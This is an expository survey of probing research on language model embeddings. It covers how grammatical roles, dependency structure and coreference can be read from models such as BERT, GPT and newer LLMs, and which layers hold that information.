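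Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that the model represents subjecthood as a matter of degree. They connect this to a tradition in linguistics in which a typical subject is both agent and topic, and some subjects are more typical than others. The results could also reflect the training data, which contained no passives, so the probes could be trained without separating grammatical subjects from agents. A probe also trained on passives might find a cleaner distinction in the vectors.

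Animacy might affect the probe because some words are more animate than others, or because the model's vector for a word changes with its role. Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023), in *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, separated these explanations by comparing the same word as subject and as object. They trained a network to turn BERT embeddings into scores on 65 features of meaning, such as whether something has a body or moves like a living thing, using people's ratings of 535 words. They then swapped the subject and object in each of 486 natural sentences, so that "A chambermaid stuck her head around the corner" became "A head stuck her chambermaid around the corner".

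The same noun scored higher on features such as "human" and "body" as a subject than as an object. Using only the predicted features, Chronis and colleagues could tell subjects from objects with 80 percent accuracy in natural sentences and 73 percent in sentences whose subject and object had been exchanged. They could also tell whether a noun came from a natural or an exchanged sentence with about 70 percent accuracy. The embedding of a noun such as "head" therefore shifts toward animacy when the noun is a subject, but keeps traces of its usual meaning.

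### What a verb's embedding contains about its subject and object

If context changes a noun's vector, the vectors of other words should also contain information about that noun. Klafka and Ettinger (2020) tested this in *Spying on your neighbors*, using five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge". They trained probes to predict the number, gender and animacy of the subject or object from the embedding of a single word. For example, a probe might have to decide from the vector for "questioned" alone whether the subject is singular or plural.

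They built the sentences so that no other word revealed the answer. For example, "questioned" has the same form after "lawyer" and "lawyers", while "questions" would reveal a singular subject. Each task had 4,000 training and 1,000 test sentences. Probes on GloVe vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence, performed at chance unless they received the vector for the noun in question. Any success on the verb's contextual embedding therefore had to come from context.

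In BERT and ELMo, the verb's embedding contained strong information about the number and animacy of the subject and object. Information about gender was weaker in BERT, where probes on words other than the subject recovered the subject's gender only about 75 percent of the time. In GPT, probes could recover the subject's number, animacy and gender almost perfectly from the verb's embedding, but nothing about the object, which the model had not yet processed. Surprisingly, GPT's embedding of the object noun contained less information about the object than about the subject, which came several words earlier.

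Identifying the exact noun was harder. When the probe had to pick the subject from 30 possible nouns, its accuracy was far above chance but well below perfect. Klafka and Ettinger take this to mean that the models pass on general properties of neighbouring words more strongly than the identity of those words.

The same patterns mostly held in longer sentences such as "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge", so they do not depend on the nouns being right beside the verb. But the subject was still the second word, and there was no third noun to confuse it with, so the probes could have been detecting properties of the first noun, whatever its grammatical role. The study shows that a verb's vector holds information about the nouns around it, but not that the vector marks one of them as the subject.

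### Reading a whole tree from distances

Edge probes are given the two ends of a relation and only have to classify it. The structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, is designed to recover which words are linked. It treats the sentence's dependency tree as a set of distances between words, each measured by the number of links on the path between them. For example, "chef" is one step from "chopped" and two steps from "onion". The pronoun "she" in "before she served it" is three steps from "chef", through "served" and "chopped".

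The probe is a single matrix *B* that maps every embedding into a new space. As Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, sets out, its predicted distance between words *i* and *j* is

*d*(*i*, *j*) = (*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ))ᵀ(*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)).

This is the squared length of the difference between the two mapped vectors. Training adjusts *B* to make the predicted distances match those in the tree. For a sentence of *n* words, the loss is

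(1/*n*²) Σ |tree distance(*i*, *j*) − *d*(*i*, *j*)|,

summed over all pairs of words. Dividing by *n*² keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating the result.

The squared length makes it possible for a tree to fit exactly. Suppose that *B* places five words of the chef sentence at these points:

| Word | Position |
|---|---|
| chopped | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| chef | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
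| onion | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| served | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| she | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

The squared distance from "chef" to "chopped" is 1, from "chef" to "onion" 1² + 1² = 2, and from "chef" to "she" 1² + 1² + 1² = 3, which match the distances in the tree. Each link is at a right angle to the others, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared lengths add up along the path. With unsquared distances, "chef", "onion" and "served" would each have to lie opposite the other two, with "chopped" in the middle, which is impossible for three points.

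Researchers turn the distances back into a tree by finding the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. They then report the proportion of true links that this tree contains, called the undirected unlabelled attachment score. Words that are close in the syntax tree also tend to be close in the sentence, so part of this score may come from word order alone.

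The structural probe cannot identify the subject because it measures only the distances between words in the parse tree. "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef" have parse trees of the same shape, so swapping "chef" and "onion" in the table would not change any distance from "chopped" or the distance between the two nouns.

### Adding the type and direction of a relation

*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the direction from one word to the other carries the missing information. In the table above, the step from "chopped" to "chef" points along the first axis, and the step from "chopped" to "onion" points along the second. If all subjects lay in one direction from their verbs and all objects in another, a probe could identify the relation from the angle.

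Their polar probe keeps the distance loss and adds an angular one. For two linked pairs of words, let *s* and *s*′ be the differences between the embeddings in each pair. The angular loss is the average of

(cos(*Bs*, *Bs*′) − *t*)²,

where *t* is 1 if the two pairs have the same type of relation and 0 if they do not. A cosine of 1 means that the two differences point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means that they are at right angles. Training minimises the distance loss plus ten times the angular loss. The researchers then average the mapped differences for each relation to get a typical direction. To label a new pair, the probe picks the relation whose typical direction lies closest to the pair's own line. Whether the difference points along that direction or against it determines which word is the head.

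The polar probe's two losses cannot both reach zero in the chef sentence, so it has to balance them. If "she" were in exactly the same direction and at the same distance from "served" as "chef" is from "chopped", it would be at (1, 0, 1, 0). Its squared distance from "chef" would then be 1, but the tree requires 3. Even so, Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the polar probe recovered the links about as well as the structural probe did.

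They tested it on English web text with BERT-large and two newer models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. To measure how well directions separate the types of relation, they used the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that two pairs with the same relation have more similar directions than two pairs with different relations, so 50 percent is chance:

| Vectors compared | AUC |
|---|---|
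| Polar probe | 95% |
| Original embeddings, no probe | 80% |
| Structural probe | 74% |
| Polar probe on a model with random weights | 50% |

The 80 percent score without a probe should be interpreted with some caution. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that it arises because words of the same part of speech cluster together, so the step from a noun to its article differs from the step from a verb to its subject. But part of speech cannot explain how a probe separates subjects from objects, since both are usually nouns attached to verbs. The chance-level score with random weights shows that the matrix could not produce the pattern by itself.

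When the probe had to find the links, their types and their directions together, it got 70.2 percent of relations right on BERT-large, 62.9 percent on Llama-2 and 60.6 percent on Mistral. These figures are far below the 95 F1 of edge probing because the task is harder and the probe is simpler. BERT-large scored highest although it is by far the smallest of the three models. One likely reason is that in Llama-2 and Mistral the vector for a subject cannot reflect a verb that comes after it. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026), by the same researchers, moves from syntax toward meaning.

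Kennedy used the older structural probe to look for structure that dependency trees leave out. "They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him" have identical dependency trees. In the second sentence, "they" do both the wanting and the annoying, but in the first, "seemed" doesn't describe something anyone does. Generative syntax, a theory with deeper trees and silent elements, represents this difference by giving "wanted" a larger clause after it, which puts "they" farther from "annoy".

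If the embeddings reflected only the dependency tree, the predicted distances should be the same after verbs like "want" as after verbs like "seem". Across 33,120 sentences and BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, the distances between content words were longer after verbs like "want", as the theory predicts. Distances to the word "to" fit the prediction less well. Kennedy takes the content-word result as strong evidence that the models have acquired the deeper structure. However, the sentences used only six verbs of each kind, and the two kinds differ in meaning as well as syntax, so something other than clause size could explain the difference.

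### Who did what to whom in newer models

A probe can also start from the role and look for the word that fills it. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained linear probes to name the subject, verb and object of a sentence from a single vector for the whole sentence. All their sentences had the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. A subject probe therefore chose among 77 nouns, and guessing would succeed about 1 percent of the time. On sentences outside the training data, the probes were almost perfect:

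| Model | Subject | Verb | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 99.26% | 100% | 96.49% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 99.83% | 100% | 99.87% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) | 99.93% | 100% | 99.87% |

Probes also scored highly at reading grammatical roles from the vector of a sentence's final full stop in three language models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. Every occupation noun could appear as subject or object, so the probes could not succeed by learning which nouns are usually subjects.

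Zhang and McCoy wanted to explain why such probes work. They propose that a sentence vector approximates a sum of bindings, each of which combines a filler, such as "actor", with a role, such as subject. For a filler vector *f* and a role vector *r*, the binding is a table containing every number in *f* multiplied by every number in *r*. The whole sentence is then

*f*(actor) ⊗ *r*(subject) + *f*(see) ⊗ *r*(verb) + *f*(chef) ⊗ *r*(object),

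followed by a linear map to the size of the model's vector. To read out the subject, one multiplies the sum by a vector *u* whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the other two. The verb and object drop out, and *f*(actor) remains.

They fitted this formula to the models' vectors and derived probes from it without training any. On EmbeddingGemma, the derived probes matched the trained ones to within 0.2 percentage points. The derived probes did less well on ModernBERT, where they correctly identified 89.6 percent of subjects and 91.5 percent of objects. These probes use the same vector for "actor" whether the actor is the subject or the object, so their success suggests that the models use the same code for a word in both roles.

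In these sentences, the subject is always the second word and the object always the last, so word position would distinguish them just as well as grammatical role. The results therefore show that current models represent the two nouns of a simple sentence differently, but not that the difference reflects grammatical role.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, varied the sentence form and obtained much less favourable results. They compared "The lawyer saved the author" with a passive that means the same, "The author was saved by the lawyer", and with an active sentence that swaps the roles, "The author saved the lawyer". In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon (an open model with 8 billion parameters), the original sentence's vector was closer to the swapped sentence's vector than to the passive's. The 117 people who rated such pairs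 judged the passive more similar to the original. Syntax therefore affects the overall similarity of these vectors more than who is agent and who is patient. But overall similarity depends on every number in the vector, and a few of those numbers might still distinguish the agent from the patient.

For this reason, Denning and colleagues also trained a classifier to decide whether two sentences had the same agent and recipient or had them swapped. They used 12 sentence forms, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man", and tested the classifier on forms that were not in its training data. This rules out the shortcuts that a fixed template allows. They found little evidence that the models' sentence vectors contain information about who gave and who received. Some of BERT's attention heads, the components that set how much each word draws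 on the others, did robustly distinguish same from swapped roles across sentence forms.

The weak result for sentence vectors may be partly due to the classifier. It was linear and received the difference between two sentence vectors, so it had the same weakness as a linear probe on two concatenated mentions. Two sentence forms with two arrangements each make four pairs, and the classifier can label at most three of them correctly unless the order of subtraction depends on the roles. A probe that identified the agent directly, tested on the same unfamiliar sentence forms, would not have this limit.

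## How well can coreference be read from embeddings?

A probe can usually tell whether two mentions in an ordinary English sentence refer to the same thing. It does little better than guessing when a pronoun has two grammatically possible antecedents and only the sense of the sentence decides between them. (An antecedent is the earlier mention that a pronoun or other expression refers back to.)

Tenney and colleagues tested both situations with their edge probe. Each cell of the table gives the F1 of the lexical baseline first and the score with context second:

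| Model | OntoNotes pairs | Winograd-style pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 75.3 → 84.0 | 54.3 → 53.5 |
| GPT | 71.8 → 86.3 | 51.7 → 53.8 |
| BERT-base | 74.9 → 90.2 | 54.3 → 54.9 |
| BERT-large | 75.7 → 91.4 | 53.0 → 61.4 |

On OntoNotes coreference, context closes about 60 percent of the gap between the lexical baseline and a perfect score for BERT-base, and about 35 percent for ELMo. For dependency relations, the figures are 75 percent for BERT-base and 69 percent for ELMo, so the models differ much more on coreference than on grammar. BERT-large scores 7.4 points higher than ELMo on coreference but less than 2 points higher on dependencies.

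The lexical baseline probably reaches about 75 because the probe gets credit for calling unlinked pairs false and because the words themselves contain clues, such as animacy or a repeated name. Context adds information from more distant words for coreference than for grammar. ELMo's lead over the convolution baseline, which receives only the nearest words, was larger on coreference than on the syntactic tasks.

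### Pronouns that grammar leaves open

The second set of pairs follows the Winograd schema, a test of pronouns that a reader can resolve only by reasoning about the situation. In one of Tenney and colleagues' examples, "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", the pronoun refers to the characters. Both nouns are plural, so number and gender don't help. The set has equal numbers of true and false pairs, so giving the same answer every time scores 50.

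Scores on this set varied widely with the training sample, so Tenney and colleagues averaged five runs, each on a random 80 percent of the training data. The 95 percent interval is about 3 points either way for most models, so ELMo, GPT and BERT-base are no better than their own lexical baselines. For BERT-large it is about 6 points either way, or roughly 55 to 67, with some runs scoring in the mid-50s and others in the high 60s. BERT-large's embeddings probably contain something useful for these pronouns, but the probe did not extract it reliably.

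The contrast suggests that much of the OntoNotes score comes from surface cues, such as agreement in number and gender, animacy, repeated words and closeness. The Winograd-style pairs remove most of these cues, and little of the performance remains. The 90 F1 score is still meaningful, because such cues settle most references in ordinary text and a model has to carry them from one word to another. But it is weak evidence of inference about who would want what.

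A simpler explanation for GPT's low score is that it processes text from left to right, so its vectors for "characters" and "they" cannot reflect the later words "want people to be happy", which decide the answer. A probe on this pair would fail even if the model had resolved the pronoun correctly by the end of the sentence. ELMo and BERT use context from both sides, so their low scores need another explanation.

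### A simpler probe finds much less

Liu and colleagues also tested pairs of mentions from OntoNotes, but with a linear probe and equal numbers of true and false pairs. The table compares their coreference scores with their scores for deciding whether two words have a dependency link. Both columns show the best single layer:

| Vectors | Coreference | Dependency links |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe (no context) | 73.0 | 74.1 |
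| ELMo | 72.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT | 76.1 | 87.0 |
| BERT-base | 76.9 | 88.8 |
| BERT-large | 81.1 | 89.6 |

Dependencies and coreference are about equally hard to predict without context. BERT-base's context adds almost 15 points for dependencies but only 4 for coreference. Context does not improve ELMo's coreference score, which is highest with the vectors that ELMo computes before mixing in any context. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models of the time captured little transferable information about entities and coreference.

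This conclusion is more pessimistic than the edge-probing scores suggest, at least partly because the probes differ. The edge probe has a hidden layer, so it can compare two mentions in more ways than Liu and colleagues' linear probe can. Liu and colleagues did not report a hidden-layer probe for coreference, but a hidden layer raised the score from 29 to 47 on another task, finding grammatical errors from ELMo's vectors. The false pairs also differ, because Liu and colleagues' false pairs have the same later mentions as the true ones, so a probe cannot succeed by learning which later mentions tend to have partners.

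The likeliest reading is that the embeddings contain a good deal of information about coreference, in a form that takes some computation to extract.

### Finding the antecedent among many words

*Probing for Referential Information in Language Models* (Sorodoc, Gulordava and Boleda, 2020) used a task closer to what a reader does with a pronoun than a yes/no judgment about one candidate. For each pronoun in OntoNotes narrative text, the probe had to pick an antecedent from the preceding 60 tokens. Any word of any earlier mention of the same entity counted as correct.

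Sorodoc and colleagues took vectors from the last layer of two language models that predict each word from the words before it, TransformerXL (a Transformer) and AWD-LSTM (a recurrent network). The probe converts each vector *h* into *o* = ReLU(*Wh* + *b*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then takes the dot product of the pronoun's *o* with each candidate's *o* and turns the results into probabilities with a softmax. They trained the probe on only 4,949 pronouns and tested it on 45,665, swapping the usual training and test parts of the corpus to have enough rare cases to analyse.

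| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nearest earlier mention | 56.1% |
| Nearest token with the same form as the pronoun | 61.3% |
| Most similar vector, no training (recurrent network) | 41.7% |
| Most similar vector, no training (Transformer) | 48.5% |
| Probe on the recurrent network | 64.8% |
| Probe on the Transformer | 75.9% |

The Transformer's vectors clearly contain more information about coreference than the simple rules provide, while the recurrent network's contain only slightly more. Raw similarity between vectors does worse than either rule, because a vector reflects everything that helps predict the next word, and reference is a small part of that.

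The Transformer probe picked a word inside some annotated mention 92.6 percent of the time. When it linked a singular pronoun to a noun, the noun was singular in 98.7 percent of cases. When the pronoun was plural, the noun was plural in 72.5 percent of cases, and some of the exceptions were correct, as when "them" refers to "the audience".

A harder test is a passage with other pronouns that refer to someone else. In the table, the last column shows the average share of pronouns in the passage that do corefer with the target, which is what a random choice among them would score:

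| Other pronouns in the passage | Transformer probe | Random pronoun |
|---|---|---|
| None with a different referent | 81.8% | 100% |
| At least one with a different referent | 73.8% | 32.0% |
| One with a different referent and the same number | 65.3% | 26.6% |
| One with a different referent and the same form | 49.1% | 20.3% |
| One with a different referent and the same gender | 48.6% | 15.7% |

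Accuracy falls sharply when agreement no longer helps identify the antecedent, but it stays well above chance. Sorodoc and colleagues take this as evidence that the models distinguish referents to some extent. Part of the remaining accuracy may come from the probe's bias towards nearby words. The pronoun "it" was the hardest, largely because it can refer to an event or a proposition. The antecedent was a verb in about 18 percent of the failures, compared with less than 2 percent of the successes.

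### Pronouns and antecedents without a trained probe

When a trained classifier predicts coreference from embeddings, there is always some doubt about how much of its success comes from the embeddings and how much from its own training. *Picking BERT's Brain* (Lepori and McCoy, 2020) avoids this problem by using representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares patterns of similarity and needs no trained classifier. If the embedding of "himself" reflects its antecedent, then two sentences with similar antecedents should have similar embeddings for "himself".

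They generated about 1,800 sentences of each of two types:

- "The person believes that the politician loves himself", where the antecedent is the second noun.
- "The person believes that the politician loves him", where the antecedent is the first noun.

For a sample of 200 sentences, they measured how much BERT-base's embedding of the pronoun differed between every pair of sentences. They then built an artificial vector for each sentence by joining the fixed GloVe vectors of the pronoun and its antecedent, and measured the differences between those. The correlation between the two sets of differences indicates how well the antecedent accounts for the pronoun's embedding. They repeated this for 100 samples, and also with the other noun in the sentence and with a random noun from outside it:

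| Pronoun | Antecedent | Other noun | Random noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| himself | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.663 |
| him | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.691 |

Only the differences within a row matter, because all three artificial vectors include the pronoun itself, which raises every correlation. The antecedent gave the best match for both types of pronoun, though the effect is small. Neither a preference for the first noun nor a preference for the nearest noun could produce this pattern. With "himself", the correlation is 0.054 higher for the antecedent than for the random noun, and 0.033 higher for the other noun, so the pronoun's embedding appears to mix both nouns, with more weight on the antecedent. The analysis assumes that "him" refers to the first noun, although in real text it could be someone outside the sentence.

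Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, studied BERT-base's attention heads directly. Each of its 12 layers has 12 heads, and each head sets its own attention weights. A head multiplies the embedding of word *i* by one matrix to get a "query" and the embedding of word *j* by another to get a "key". The attention weight comes from their dot product:

score(*i*, *j*) = (*W*_Q *h*ᵢ)ᵀ(*W*_K *h*ⱼ) = *h*ᵢᵀ(*W*_QᵀW_K)*h*ⱼ.

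This has the same form as the bilinear probe described earlier, with *W*_QᵀW_K in place of *A*. An attention head that links pronouns to antecedents is therefore in effect a coreference probe, but BERT learned its matrices by filling in hidden words, without coreference labels.

For each mention with an antecedent, Clark and colleagues took its main word and checked whether the word with the highest attention weight was the main word of an antecedent. The best of the 144 heads was the fourth head in layer 5:

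| Method | All | Pronouns | Names | Other noun phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest mention | 27% | 29% | 29% | 19% |
| Nearest mention with the same main word | 52% | 47% | 67% | 40% |
| Attention head | 65% | 64% | 73% | 58% |
| Rule-based system | 69% | 70% | 77% | 60% |

One attention head does almost as well as the rule-based system, which looks first for an identical phrase, then for the same main word, then for agreement in number, gender and person. The head's advantage over word matching is largest for ordinary noun phrases, perhaps because it can match synonyms, as Clark and colleagues suggest. The test favours the head because Clark and colleagues cut documents to 128 tokens, which removes the longest links, and used the labels to find the best head.

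Another worry is that an attention head may link words merely because they often occur together. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, found that many highly ranked heads highlight frequent word pairs whether or not the words are related. They lowered the rank of heads that also responded to unrelated pairs or to pairs with one word in an ungrammatical form. The BERT heads that then ranked highest were better at finding related words that rarely occur together, by an average of 9 points across five relations, including coreference. The coreference result is less secure than the others because its labels came from another model, SpanBERT, rather than annotators.

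Reviews of the attention research also describe a limited effect. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) cites a finding that BERT's attention weights between related words were close to uniform, with some sensitivity to distracting words. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a study of reflexives in which attention favoured the correct antecedent but did not always follow the patterns that linguists find in natural language. These findings are compatible with Clark and colleagues' result if only a few heads specialise in coreference.

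### From links between mentions to a record of an entity

All of these methods look for a link between two expressions. A reader of the chef sentence also understands that a single onion was whole, is now in pieces and has reached the table. Embeddings could encode the links without representing the onion and what happened to it.

Separate yes/no answers about pairs of mentions can contradict one another. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) prompted Llama and Mistral models to judge OntoNotes mentions pair by pair. The best strategy, with Llama, reached an F1 of 0.834 but produced 15,086 contradictions among sets of three mentions. With an added step that forces the answers to be consistent, and with three examples in the prompt instead of five, F1 was 0.842 with no contradictions. These results come from the models' answers, not their embeddings, but a pairwise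 probe has the same weakness.

To test whether embeddings track entities across a whole document, Sorodoc and colleagues trained a second probe to give high similarity to any two pronouns that refer to the same entity. They then compared pairs with the same form, such as two uses of "she". At any given distance, coreferring pairs were more similar on average than other pairs. But similarity fell quickly with distance, so distant mentions of one woman were less similar than nearby mentions of two different women. The embeddings contain some information about which entity a pronoun refers to, but not a stable label that identifies the entity throughout a document.

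Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, probed for the state of an entity, meaning its current properties and relations. They used BART and T5, two Transformers with bidirectional encoders. In the Alchemy dataset, each text lists the contents of several beakers, then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. The probe received the average embedding of the words that declare a beaker's initial contents, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", and the model's embedding of a statement about the beaker's final contents. From these two vectors, the probe had to label the statement true or false. In TextWorld, a text game with rooms, containers and keys, a statement could also be unknown, since the player may not have opened every chest.

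The table shows how often the probe labelled every statement about an entity, or pair of entities, correctly:

| Method | Alchemy | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 95.2% |
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 96.9% |
| Probe on a model with random weights | 64.9% | 74.5% |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7% | 74.1% |
| Probe without a language model | 32.4% | 81.8% |

The Alchemy probe predicted a beaker's final contents from the embeddings of words describing its initial contents. It can beat a rule that assumes nothing changed only if those embeddings also contain information from later instructions. It beat that rule by about 12 points, a modest gain. The probe got every beaker right in only 7.6 percent of texts with BART and 14.3 percent with T5. The TextWorld figures for the complete state were higher, at 48.7 and 53.8 percent.

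Li and colleagues further trained both models on texts from each dataset before freezing them. Without that step, T5 still scored 74.1 percent on Alchemy and BART scored 69.3 percent, so most of the effect comes from the original training on general text. In TextWorld, the probe did slightly better on an entity's last mention than on its first (97.6 against 95.9 percent for T5).

The results of state probes also depend on how researchers build and train the probes. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026), which decodes the changing state of a story from frozen embeddings, concludes that interpreting the results requires accounting for both the decoder's built-in assumptions and its training labels.

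### Models that read from left to right

Most current language models are decoder-only Transformers, which, like GPT, don't let a word draw on later words. This restriction also affects attention-based probes. *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set* (2025), which studies how stretches of text relate to each other, uses only half of each attention matrix because the model masks the other half.

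In a language model that reads only left to right, a word's embedding can't reflect the words after it. When two words corefer, only the embedding of the later one can therefore reflect the link between them. In "The chef chopped the onion before she served it", the later word is "she". In "Before she served it, the chef chopped the onion", it is "chef".

The left-to-right restriction has little effect when the antecedent comes first and the earlier text is enough to identify it. GPT beat ELMo on OntoNotes pairs, 86.3 to 84.0, although ELMo uses context from both sides. Both of Sorodoc and colleagues' models also process text from left to right. The restriction has a large effect when the decisive words come after both mentions, as in the example about characters and audiences. A fair test of a decoder-only model on such sentences has to use the vector of a later word.

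Li and colleagues' Alchemy probe would fail on a decoder-only model for the same reason. The embeddings of "the first beaker has 2 green" could not change when a later instruction empties the beaker. A researcher would have to look at a later mention of the beaker, or at the end of the text.

Even there, the full state may not be available in one place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* tested Llama-3.1-70B on texts that describe objects moving among seven boxes and end with a question about one box. Probes on the vector at the end of the question did not consistently recover the contents of all the boxes. To test whether the model updates a box's contents step by step, the study also trained probes on the box names inside each sentence that describes a move. The results suggest that it does not, and that it gathers a box's contents only after the question names that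 box. A Transformer can work this way without keeping a running summary because every earlier vector remains available to later words. The accuracy figures can mislead because most objects are absent from any given box, so a probe that always answers "not present" can score well.

A decoder-only model also has to predict a pronoun from the tokens before it. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) studied this process by swapping internal values between runs of a model and checking which pronoun it predicted. In the middle layers, attention heads at the last token before the pronoun gather information about the entity or group to refer to and add it to that token's vector. A later head uses this information to select the pronoun. The heads tend to treat two entities as a group if they are related kinds of thing and a suitable conjunction joins them. Another head carries coreference information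 about all the entities mentioned. If this account holds generally, a probe applied only to the mentions will miss information about reference that a decoder-only model stores in the vector of the token before the pronoun.

### What the datasets count as coreference

A coreference probe learns its annotators' definition of coreference, which differs between corpora. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) examines this problem with ideas from the social sciences, where researchers often measure things they cannot observe directly. These ideas include contestedness, which is disagreement about what the thing being measured is, and convergent validity, which is agreement among the results of different tests.

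Coreference tests do poorly on both. Porada compared seven datasets and found that differences in systems' results often went together with differences in how the datasets define and annotate coreference. One problem is expressions that could be generic, meaning about a kind of thing rather than a particular one. In "Chefs work late because they have to clean up", annotators have to decide whether "chefs" and "they" refer to anything that could be the same. The datasets also rank systems differently.

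Porada's work concerns systems that resolve coreference, not probes, but probes take their labels from the same corpora. A probe that scores 90 F1 on OntoNotes agrees closely with the OntoNotes annotators about the pairs of mentions they marked. The same embeddings could yield a different score under another definition of coreference. Results already differ between Tenney and colleagues' two datasets. BERT-base scores 6 points higher than ELMo on OntoNotes pairs, but the difference on Winograd-style pairs is within the margin of error.

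Newer models still have this problem. Porada finds that language models do well on standard coreference benchmarks but remain sensitive to small changes in the test. Porada also tested whether models judge the plausibility of events consistently, since readers often resolve a pronoun by choosing the more plausible reading. Some models rated it highly plausible that a person breathes, but not that a dentist does. Such a model could resolve a pronoun correctly in one sentence but fail when a more specific noun replaces the antecedent. A probe's score on one set of sentences may therefore not carry over to close paraphrases of them.

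## In which layers can roles and coreference be read?

On average, grammatical relations can be read from earlier layers of BERT than coreference can. Researchers disagree about what this order means, because examples differ widely and the layer where a probe succeeds may not be the layer that computed the information.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) made the best-known case for such an order in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. Older language software often worked as a pipeline, in which one program labelled parts of speech, the next used those labels to parse the sentence, and later ones looked for names, semantic roles and coreference. Tenney, Das and Pavlick argue that the same steps appear in the same order across BERT's layers. They used the edge probe with its learned mixture of layers and summarised the results with two measures.

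### Centre of gravity and expected layer

The first measure, the centre of gravity, uses the mixing weights *s*₀ to *s*_L that the probe learns when it has access to every layer of a model with *L* layers. It is the average layer number, weighted by those weights:

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · *s*_ℓ, summed from ℓ = 0 to *L*.

The second measure, the expected layer, requires a series of probes. The first probe receives only the context-free vectors, the next receives those and layer 1, the next adds layer 2, and so on. The gain from layer ℓ is the difference between two neighbouring probes' scores:

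Δ_ℓ = score with layers 0 to ℓ − score with layers 0 to ℓ − 1.

The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ, summed from ℓ = 1 to *L*.

Suppose that a model has four layers and that a dependency probe gives these invented results:

| Layer | Mixing weight | F1 with layers up to this one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 80 | |
| 1 | 0.15 | 88 | 8 |
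| 2 | 0.25 | 92 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 94 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 95 | 1 |

The centre of gravity is 0.15 + 0.50 + 0.90 + 0.80 = 2.35. The expected layer is (8 + 8 + 6 + 4) / 15, or about 1.73. Layer 3 has the largest weight although it adds only two points, perhaps because it holds more clearly what layers 1 and 2 already contain. The centre of gravity reflects which layers the probe relies on when it can use all of them, while the expected layer reflects how early the probe could have given its answers. The expected layer also leaves out the 80 points the probe scored without context.

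Tenney, Das and Pavlick obtained these values for BERT-large, which has 24 layers:

| Task | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency relations | 5.69 | 13.75 |
| Semantic roles | 6.54 | 13.63 |
| Coreference | 9.47 | 15.80 |

Coreference comes last by both expected layer and centre of gravity. Dependencies come less than one layer before semantic roles by expected layer, but very slightly after them by centre of gravity. Although coreference comes last, its expected layer is still in the lower half of the network.

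This order describes whole datasets, and single sentences can depart from it. Tenney, Das and Pavlick traced the probes' predictions for "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where "toronto" is a sports team. The predicted semantic role of "toronto", the one who undergoes the action, was stable by layer 2 or 3, but its predicted type changed from place to organisation only in layers 3 to 7. A strict pipeline would have identified the name first. Tenney, Das and Pavlick take such cases as evidence that BERT can use higher-level information to revise lower-level decisions.

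### Do the averages show separate stages?

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) reanalysed these results in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* and judged the evidence for a pipeline inconclusive. They first checked how closely each measure follows the pipeline order across the study's eight tasks. The expected layer follows it very closely, with a correlation of 0.933. The correlation for the centre of gravity is only 0.319, which could easily be due to chance with so few tasks.

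Niu and colleagues mainly object that the expected layer can be high even for a task that has no particular layer. If each of BERT-large's 24 layers added the same small gain, the expected layer would be 12.5, although layers 12 and 13 would matter no more than any others. They found that the gains for the three most semantic tasks, including coreference, are not concentrated in any part of the network. Coreference's expected layer of 9.47 may therefore come from many small improvements throughout the network. The largest single gain came in the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in the first layer for six of them.

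Niu and colleagues also object to averaging layer numbers at all. The numbers give the order of the layers, but the step from layer 2 to layer 3 may not involve as much processing as the step from layer 20 to layer 21. They instead ranked each task's layers by gain and measured how consistently the gains shrink with depth. A score of 1 would mean that every layer added less than the one before it, so a task that depends on deep layers should score low. Dependencies scored 0.493, coreference 0.428 and semantic roles 0.333, which puts coreference between the other two. These figures are approximate because they had to read the ranks from unnumbered bar charts. Across the eight tasks, the scores still match the pipeline order fairly well, with a correlation of −0.793.

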